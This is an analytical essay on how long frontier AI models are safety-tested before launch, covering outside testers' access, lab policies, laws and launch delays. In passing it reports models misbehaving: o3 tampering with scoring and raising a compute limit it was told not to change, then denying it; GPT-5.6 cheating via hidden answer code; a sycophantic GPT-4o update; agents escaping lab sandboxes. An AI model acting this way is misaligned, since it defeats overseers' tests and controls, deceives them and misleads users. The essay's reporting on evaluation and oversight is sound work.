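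OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before safety tests began. One person complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The party probably matters less than it seems to, since staff expected the model to pass and OpenAI could have cancelled the event if it didn't.

The comments of the representative of OpenAI's preparedness team are more telling, because he was defending the tests and had little reason to exaggerate the time pressure. He said a week had been enough to complete them, but he also called the timing "squeezed", said this was not the best way to do it, and recalled that the team had agreed afterwards not to do it again.

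OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She pointed to extensive internal and external tests and to the multimedia features that OpenAI had held back, and said the company would allow more time in future. Her statement is compatible with the complaints, because OpenAI could have run every test it planned and still left its Safety Advisory Group too little time to consider the results.

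The single week covers only the tests for catastrophic risks, and some outside testers had much longer. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) could use various snapshots of GPT-4o from early March until late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch and ending about six weeks after it.

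The Post did not report why OpenAI's leaders had picked that date. Kahn and colleagues reported the link with Google, and their sources also said that Mira Murati had turned down the safety staff's request for more time. The two reports make GPT-4o the best-supported case of a rival's event shortening a safety test, but they don't show how much testing OpenAI lost. It isn't clear how much more time the staff wanted, and nobody has said publicly what they would have done with it.

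Google's conference can't explain all the hurry at OpenAI either. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o came out, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

### From months to days

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI launched o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut its testing time. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted one person then testing a model, who called the practice "reckless" and said OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

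The sources also objected to OpenAI testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI ran some of its tests on checkpoints and then kept developing the model before launch. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

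The other complaint was about fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrow subject. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon, or helps badly, might become more capable after fine-tuning on suitable data. OpenAI had committed to testing for this kind of misuse, but the Financial Times reported that it had done so only with older, less capable models. The Decoder pointed out that the safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

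Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, answered that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

Eight sources are more than most accounts of a hurried launch have, and they included people who were doing the testing. But their comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the decline in testing time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and did not plan to launch it until early the next year, so it got six months of testing partly because the schedule allowed it. GPT-4 was also a much bigger advance over its predecessor than most later models were. No public figure shows whether OpenAI ever spent as long testing any other model.

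### What is on record for each model

METR, a research nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, is the best source on several launches because it publishes details of its access to the models.

| Model and launch date | From trained model to launch | Time for testers | Who says so | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | About seven months | About six months | OpenAI on training, the Financial Times on testing | Launch day |
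| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Unknown | One week for catastrophic risks, about ten weeks for red teamers | The Washington Post, OpenAI | 87 days after launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | – | None three weeks after launch |
| GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | – | None |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | Unknown, but OpenAI showed an earlier version in December | Days for some testers, 15 days or three weeks for METR | The Financial Times, OpenAI, METR | Launch day |
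| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Unknown, but METR had a checkpoint four weeks earlier | Three weeks for METR | METR | Launch day |

Only GPT-4 has a public date for the end of training. Later models often have no single end date, because labs keep refining them until shortly before launch and sometimes afterward. OpenAI previewed one version of o3 in December 2024 and released a different one four months later, which may have been only weeks old. Testing of o3 can therefore be described as long or short, depending on the starting date chosen.

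OpenAI wrote in o3's system card that METR's work on the model took 15 days, while METR wrote that it took "only three weeks". The figures may differ because only one includes preparation and writing.

The missing system cards are a bigger obstacle. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get its own card. Google had not published a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after the launch, although many people then considered it the most capable model on the market. Fortune reported that this broke promises Google had made to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. OpenAI had also launched its deep research tool weeks before publishing a safety report on it.

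GPT-4o's system card shows that a late report doesn't necessarily mean late testing. But when a lab publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it hasn't finished its tests or just hasn't written them up. Governments don't always provide this information either. In January 2026, a member of the British parliament asked which labs had given the country's AI Security Institute access to their newest models before launch, as Google had for Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

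### How long outside testers had

More figures on testing time are available for outside testers than for the labs' own staff. The table below draws mainly on miclchen, who used an AI model to help compile quotations from system cards and testers' reports, and checked only some of the quotations. The table leaves out the many launches for which nobody has disclosed how long testing lasted. Apollo Research, which appears in the table, tests models for deception, and SecureBio tests whether they could help someone cause a biological disaster.

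| Launch | Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About a week |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| April 2025 | o3 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
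| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures don't show a steady decline. The time METR had to test OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, and much of the increase came while the Financial Times's sources were complaining. The British institute's time to test Anthropic's models fell over the following winter. Anthropic described the arrangements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as made on "fairly short notice".

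Nearly all the periods are short by the standard the European Union adopted in July 2025. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 working days are appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 exactly 20 working days before the launch, and no other tester in the table had that long.

What can a tester do in less time? In UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024, the institute described three levels of testing:

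- Light tests are automated. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- Standard tests add manual work, such as inventing new attacks on the model's safeguards, and take one to two weeks.
- The deepest tests take several weeks. They use teams of experts and sometimes compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

By that scale, three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 were enough only for light tests, although the institute may have become faster since 2024. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) similarly concludes that outside testers with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that fail.

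Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of a lack of time reducing what the public learned. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop.

#### Inside a two-week test

Testers can have less usable time than their access dates suggest. METR published a day-by-day account of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the coding model that OpenAI launched on 19 November 2025. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and a newer one on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR to treat the newer checkpoint as final. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

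Unless METR says otherwise, the results in its published report date from after the warning. The evaluation officially took two weeks, but METR collected its main results in the last week before launch and had only two days before it sent the draft.

METR still did a good deal of checking. It used an AI monitor to search 385 of the model's attempts at tasks for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and METR's staff confirmed 14 by hand. But METR could not compare the model's performance in different software set-ups on exactly the same tasks, and it read only 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning when looking for signs that the model was hiding its abilities. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it did not independently verify for several key assumptions, such as whether OpenAI had trained the model in a way that would encourage it to conceal its reasoning.

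#### When testers can speak

OpenAI's contracts make it difficult for outside testers to slow a launch by alerting the public. According to excerpts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers must submit their work for approval before publishing it, and anything they learn from a model that is not yet public counts as confidential.

*Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists reports by METR. METR published its reports on GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day OpenAI launched each model. Its report on GPT-4o came out 86 days after the launch.

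METR does not accept payment for this work, and it wrote that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report had not changed its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. So although an outside tester can give a lab a reason to delay a launch, it can't easily put public pressure on the lab beforehand.

### How far was competition the cause?

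According to The Decoder, people who spoke to the Financial Times said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. They were describing a general race rather than an attempt to beat a particular rival to a particular date. Their account is plausible because the lead on Epoch AI's index changed so often that a lab could expect three or four changes during six months of testing a finished model.

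The timing of o3's launch gives little sign that OpenAI cut testing short to meet a date. On 4 April Altman revived the plan to launch o3 separately, and the launch followed 12 days later. If METR's work took at least 15 days, it started by about 1 April, so testing was already under way when Altman announced the change.

The dates of safety tests around the crowded launches of November 2025 also help show whether Gemini 3 led rivals to cut testing. METR sent OpenAI its draft report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max four days before Google launched Gemini 3. The British institute began testing Claude Opus 4.5 five days before that launch and continued for eight days. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can have cut those tests in reaction to the launch. They could have planned short tests because they expected Gemini 3, but no tester has said so.

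GPT-5 also fits poorly with the idea that crowded launches lead to hurried testing. It came out two days after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all announced new models, yet its outside testing was the longest in the table. Claude Opus 4.6 fits the idea better, since Anthropic launched it less than half an hour before a rival coding model from OpenAI and gave the British institute three working days to test it. But no insider has linked the length of that testing to the timing of the launch.

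Murati testified in 2026 that Altman wrongly told her a model could skip the safety board. Her testimony concerns OpenAI's internal review and is not evidence that a rival's launch date shortened any test.

#### Smaller steps between models

Testing can reasonably take less time when a model differs little from one already tested. METR had studied GPT-5 three months before GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so it mainly checked whether the new model was a small step beyond GPT-5. METR measures ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. That length was about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for the new model, which METR called a low-risk, incremental improvement.

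GPT-4o may also have needed a shorter test than GPT-4, since CSET had judged it only slightly more sophisticated than the model before it. But this explanation doesn't work for o3, whose capabilities called for more testing. According to OpenAI, METR found that o3 outperformed every other public model it had tested and did better than earlier trends had predicted.

A lab that compares each model only with the previous one may also never fully test how far the series has come through small steps.

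#### Automated tests

Heidecke's explanation has some support. Automated tests can cover many subjects in a few days, and a lab can reuse them for each new model. With METR's monitor, for example, staff had to read 27 attempts instead of 385.

The UK AI Security Institute, however, warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, because they don't resemble the way people use a model. The institute uses them to decide where slower tests are needed. A lab that replaced the slower tests with automated ones would save time but learn less about its model. The Financial Times's sources said this was happening at OpenAI, where they described testing as shorter and less thorough, with fewer resources.

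#### Testing during training

Testers who start on early checkpoints can do much of their work before the model is finished, so the final test can be short even when the total testing time is not. GPT-4o's red teamers worked this way for ten weeks. OpenAI also gave outside testers early checkpoints and the final candidates of o3, though METR evaluated only earlier checkpoints.

A model can change between testing and launch. METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for a week, so its results may not describe exactly what customers received. How much this matters depends on how much more training the lab did, and outsiders usually have to rely on the lab for that information.

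#### More launches

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic launched more than three times as many models in 2025 as in 2023, so a testing team of the same size would have had less than a third as much time for each. Labs have hired more testers since 2023, but outside organisations such as METR and Apollo are small, and several labs want their help at the same time.

This explanation overlaps with competition, because labs launch more often partly to keep up with one another. A lab could therefore test each model less because of its rivals without timing a launch to beat one of them. That kind of pressure is probably more common than the kind OpenAI seems to have faced with GPT-4o, and it is harder to prove because no single decision reveals it.

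#### Access withdrawn for other reasons

A tester can also lose access altogether. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company kept from the public because of its hacking abilities. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

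Anthropic did not let the institute test the next version, Mythos 5.1, before launching it to approved partners on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a Financial Times report that similar American organisations got access, and described fears of a "protectionist" trend. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) noted that the decision caused concern inside the British government. If Anthropic had only been short of time, it would have had less reason to treat the two countries differently.

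### Would more time have found more?

Some tests improve with more time. To find the most a model can do, a tester has to try different prompts and tools, and each improvement may reveal a new ability. After six days with o1-preview, METR found that the model did no better than existing ones but could not confidently put an upper limit on its abilities. METR said much the same about o3. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had used only simple tools and expected more effort to produce higher scores.

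The number of days spent on testing is a poor measure of effort, which also depends on staff and computing power. In July 2026, the British institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking abilities and that the most informative tests may be expensive (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

The access testers get also matters. For GPT-5, OpenAI let some testers read the model's private reasoning and gave others a version with fewer safeguards. It also answered a list of questions from METR about how it had trained the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the evaluation a big step forward and credited the answers and the reasoning. These helped METR judge whether the model was deliberately underperforming, and a longer test without them would have been less convincing.

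Short tests can also find serious problems. In its limited time with o3, METR found that the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at one task. Apollo gave o3 a computing budget of 100 credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500, then denied it when asked. OpenAI published both findings and launched o3 anyway. Apollo thought such behaviour was unlikely to cause a catastrophe but could do smaller harm, for example if the model misled someone about a mistake in its code.

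#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure from this period had little to do with how long testing lasted. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. The rollout finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

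OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI thinks the ratings weakened another part of the training that had limited flattery.

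The updated model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their suspicion. It chose to rely on the good scores rather than the testers' impressions.

Another month of the same tests would probably not have caught the problem. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery, so more data would also have looked favorable. Extra time might have helped the expert testers work out what was bothering them. But OpenAI launched despite already having their warning, so it lacked a suitable test and the willingness to act on the warning without one.

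OpenAI's remedies mostly fit that diagnosis. It promised to test for sycophancy, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch and to give more weight to its experts' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Only this last change would necessarily make testing much longer.

OpenAI's account doesn't mention a competitor, and nobody has shown that one influenced the date. The number of launches may have contributed, since this was one of several updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it. Afterwards the company concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is a good argument against testing small updates only lightly.

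Other failures also depended more on the choice of test than on how long testing lasted. ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which a month of testing with short ones would miss but a few days of testing with very long ones might reveal. Google could have checked Bard's claim about the telescope in a few minutes.

#### GPT-5.6 and the limits of testing before a launch

METR had much better access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed in June 2026, than to o3. OpenAI provided the final model, its private reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. METR still could not measure the model's abilities reliably, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it found hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

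METR (2026) calculated how long a task GPT-5.6 could complete half the time, and the answer depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Length of task |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. More days of the same tests would have produced more cheating. METR would have needed longer tasks that the model could not cheat on. A few weeks with a new model is too short to build those, so testers have to build them between launches.

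METR nevertheless found the cheating slightly reassuring, because if OpenAI and METR could spot such obvious misbehaviour, they would probably also notice something more dangerous. METR would worry more if a later model seemed to behave well, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR argued that a tester can't rule that out in the weeks before a launch without deep access to the lab's internal systems.

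A lab's own staff also use its models before the public can. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes recent incidents in which weak monitoring inside labs let AI agents escape their restricted environments and reach outside systems. No one independent had properly examined the labs' internal controls before these incidents, and postponing a public launch would not have prevented them. The paper proposes that outside evaluators work within a lab, with access similar to a remote employee's. They could then examine how the lab uses a model long before it sets a launch date.

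## When did labs wait although rivals were moving?

Labs sometimes held a product back while their competitors were launching. They said they wanted more safety tests or better safeguards, that the model was not good enough yet, or that they had too few chips to train or run it.

| Product | What happened | Reason given | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's voice mode | Promised within weeks in May 2024, launched in the autumn | More safety tests | Safety |
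| GPT-5 | Promised within months in February 2025, launched in August | Harder to build than expected, room for improvement, too little capacity | Quality and supply |
| gpt-oss | Postponed in June and July 2025, launched on 5 August | A research advance, then more safety tests | Quality, then safety |
| DeepSeek-R2 | Expected by May 2025, did not appear that year | Poor performance and problems with chips, according to press reports | Quality and supply |
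| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited to selected organisations in April 2026 | The model's hacking abilities | Safety |
| Anthropic's next model | Start of training moved from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest | Security and alignment | Safety |

### GPT-5, gpt-oss and R2

OpenAI launched GPT-5 almost six months after Altman first promised it. But he had only said it would take "months", and OpenAI launched o3 in the meantime, so it delayed one product but kept competing.

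OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss looks more deliberate. On Friday 11 July 2025, Altman said that OpenAI would postpone the open-weight model it had planned to release the following week. He wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and pointed out that a lab cannot take back weights it has published. Moonshot launched Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, the same day.

OpenAI's launch post in August gives some support to the official reason for the delay. In it, OpenAI described how it had fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology and cybersecurity data to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI had not run this kind of test on its newer models. OpenAI didn't say how much of this work it did after 11 July, so the tests don't rule out that it also wanted time to improve gpt-oss after seeing a better free model. The final delay lasted 25 days.

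DeepSeek never published a release date for R2, the expected successor to DeepSeek-R1, so the evidence about it comes entirely from anonymous sources. Reuters reported in February 2025 that the company had planned to launch R2 in early May and now wanted to release it sooner. In June, The Information reported that Liang Wenfeng was unhappy with the model's performance. In August, the Financial Times attributed the delay partly to failed attempts to train the model on Huawei's chips. If all three reports are right, DeepSeek tried to launch R2 early but couldn't.

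### What the labs' own rules say about rivals

On 15 April 2025, the day before it launched o3, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it handles the most serious risks from its models. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to meet four conditions:

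- rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Critics attacked the clause at once. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said it signaled a coming race to the bottom (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said such a race was already speeding up.

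The conditions answer part of this criticism, because OpenAI must keep its safeguards stricter than its competitor's and can't change its rules in secret. But OpenAI decides whether the overall risk has risen, and it can more easily argue that its own model adds little risk when a dangerous rival model already exists. If every lab reasoned this way, each could lower its safeguards a little after the last one did.

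GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

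Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets out the reasoning. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore promises to delay in only two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
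- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. The promise to wait when ahead no longer applies if Anthropic has a close competitor, and a single careless competitor cancels the promise to match the others. In a tight race with one careless lab, Anthropic would therefore have no firm commitment to delay, although Anthropic says in the policy that it would still "strongly consider" a pause.

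Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, is less specific. Google wrote that some precautions lose much of their value unless the whole industry takes them, and that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar rules. It listed no conditions like OpenAI's and did not promise to wait if it had a clear lead.

All three policies therefore allow for a careless rival, but none covers the more common case of a rival about to launch an ordinary product. OpenAI's clause, for example, would not justify shortening a test because of Google I/O. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the labs' policies cover whether to deploy a dangerous model, but not how to time its release.

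### What the law requires before a launch

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, is one of two sets of rules that now directly affect launch dates. It took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a report on such a model by the day it deploys the model, and a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks in the report. A large lab that published its report months after the launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would now break the law if the model was above the computing threshold.

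SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish. This makes a voluntary promise to delay enforceable, but it gives labs a reason to write exceptions into their policies, such as the clauses about rivals. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A model that earns $1 billion a year makes that much in about nine hours, so the fine alone would not persuade a lab to wait.

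The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but labs can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A lab that signs the code agrees to put a model on the market only if it judges the serious risks acceptable. It must also normally send the EU's AI Office a report on those risks by launch. The code's standard of 20 working days for most outside tests could affect launch dates more, since few testers have had that long.

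Neither set of rules requires a lab to wait a fixed time before launching. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets both, but it still bases its decisions on the Preparedness Framework.

### Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. According to Landolt and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to find and fix 271 security flaws.

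Landolt and colleagues used game theory to study why this kind of head start might help. In their model, better AI speeds up both attackers and defenders. But a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit.

To see why the order of access matters, suppose each step takes two weeks with an old model and one week with a new one, and that shipping a finished patch takes no time.

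| Who has the new model | Defender has a patch after | Attacker can strike after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Both sides | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |

The defender finishes first only when it alone has the new model. In practice, it needs a longer head start than finishing first requires, because users take time to install patches and attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes.

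Landolt and colleagues found that giving defenders early access was best for both the defenders and the lab, even after counting the lab's losses from delaying a public launch. The result held across the range of capabilities they tried, but those capabilities are rough estimates from a panel of language models used in place of human experts.

The head start also depends on other labs. If a competitor sells a model that is just as good at hacking, attackers can use that one, and the first lab gives up sales without protecting anybody for long. A restricted release therefore makes the most sense for a lab with a clear lead in the dangerous skill, as Anthropic seems to have had. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 later in April.

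Anthropic may have had other reasons. A restricted release needs fewer chips than a public one, and the company could keep selling its other models in the meantime.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei described several delays at different stages of a model's life. News reports sometimes conflated them.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks, from November to January at the earliest, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

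Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models, with no fixed end date. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses, were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

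#### How costly was it?

Amodei said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. That is a real sacrifice if it lasts. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors do not seem to have expected the delays to do much damage.

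Anthropic also stood to gain from a show of restraint. Nolan reported that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters less than two weeks earlier, on the day its shares began trading. Days before the protest, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now use its chips for post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose such a trick. The public can't check this, because Amodei's account is the only evidence of the original November start. METR, SecureBio and Accenture may be better able to, since Anthropic has given their evaluators access similar to an employee's.

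#### What difference does six weeks make?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote that the true figure was probably slightly higher. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's research continues, and by January its researchers may have better methods that would make up for most of the lost time. The estimate covers capabilities rather than launch dates, so a customer might still wait six weeks longer for the next model.

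Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. According to Lifland, the wait would have a larger effect if it continued while AI took over more of AI research. It would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stressed that all these figures are very uncertain.

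Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long a lab or a country can wait. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he wants the United States to pause AI research soon and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

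### Do labs wait more readily when they are ahead?

Most of the safety delays cost the lab little revenue. OpenAI sold GPT-4o's text and image features while it tested the voice mode, and it had always planned to give gpt-oss away. Anthropic sold other Claude models while it restricted Mythos Preview, and delaying the training of a future model doesn't stop a lab from selling its current ones. The main exception is Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022, because it had no other model to sell.

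A lab's lead over its rivals may also affect whether it waits. Anthropic's policy explicitly makes its willingness to wait depend on having a lead. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A lab with a clear lead should feel less of that pressure, but a narrow lead can be a reason either to hurry or to wait.

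Labs delayed launches for safety five times, counting Claude in 2022, and the delaying lab was arguably ahead in four of those cases. The exception is gpt-oss, because DeepSeek and Moonshot already had strong open-weight models. If three labs were equally likely to delay regardless of which was ahead, the leader would account for at least four of five delays only about 5 per cent of the time.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because it is doubtful that Anthropic was ahead in two of the cases. In November 2026 it had close rivals, and if that case counts as a tie, the leader accounts for three of the five delays. Chance would produce at least that many 21 per cent of the time. In 2022, OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before Anthropic's delay ended, so Claude was ahead only of the models the public could use. If that delay isn't counted as the leader's either, the probability of getting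 at least as many by chance rises to 54 per cent.

Anthropic was also responsible for three of the five delays, so the pattern may reflect one company's habits rather than the effect of a lead. The list includes only delays that a lab or its staff made public, so it would omit a launch that a lab quietly postponed by a month to finish its tests, whether that lab was ahead or behind.
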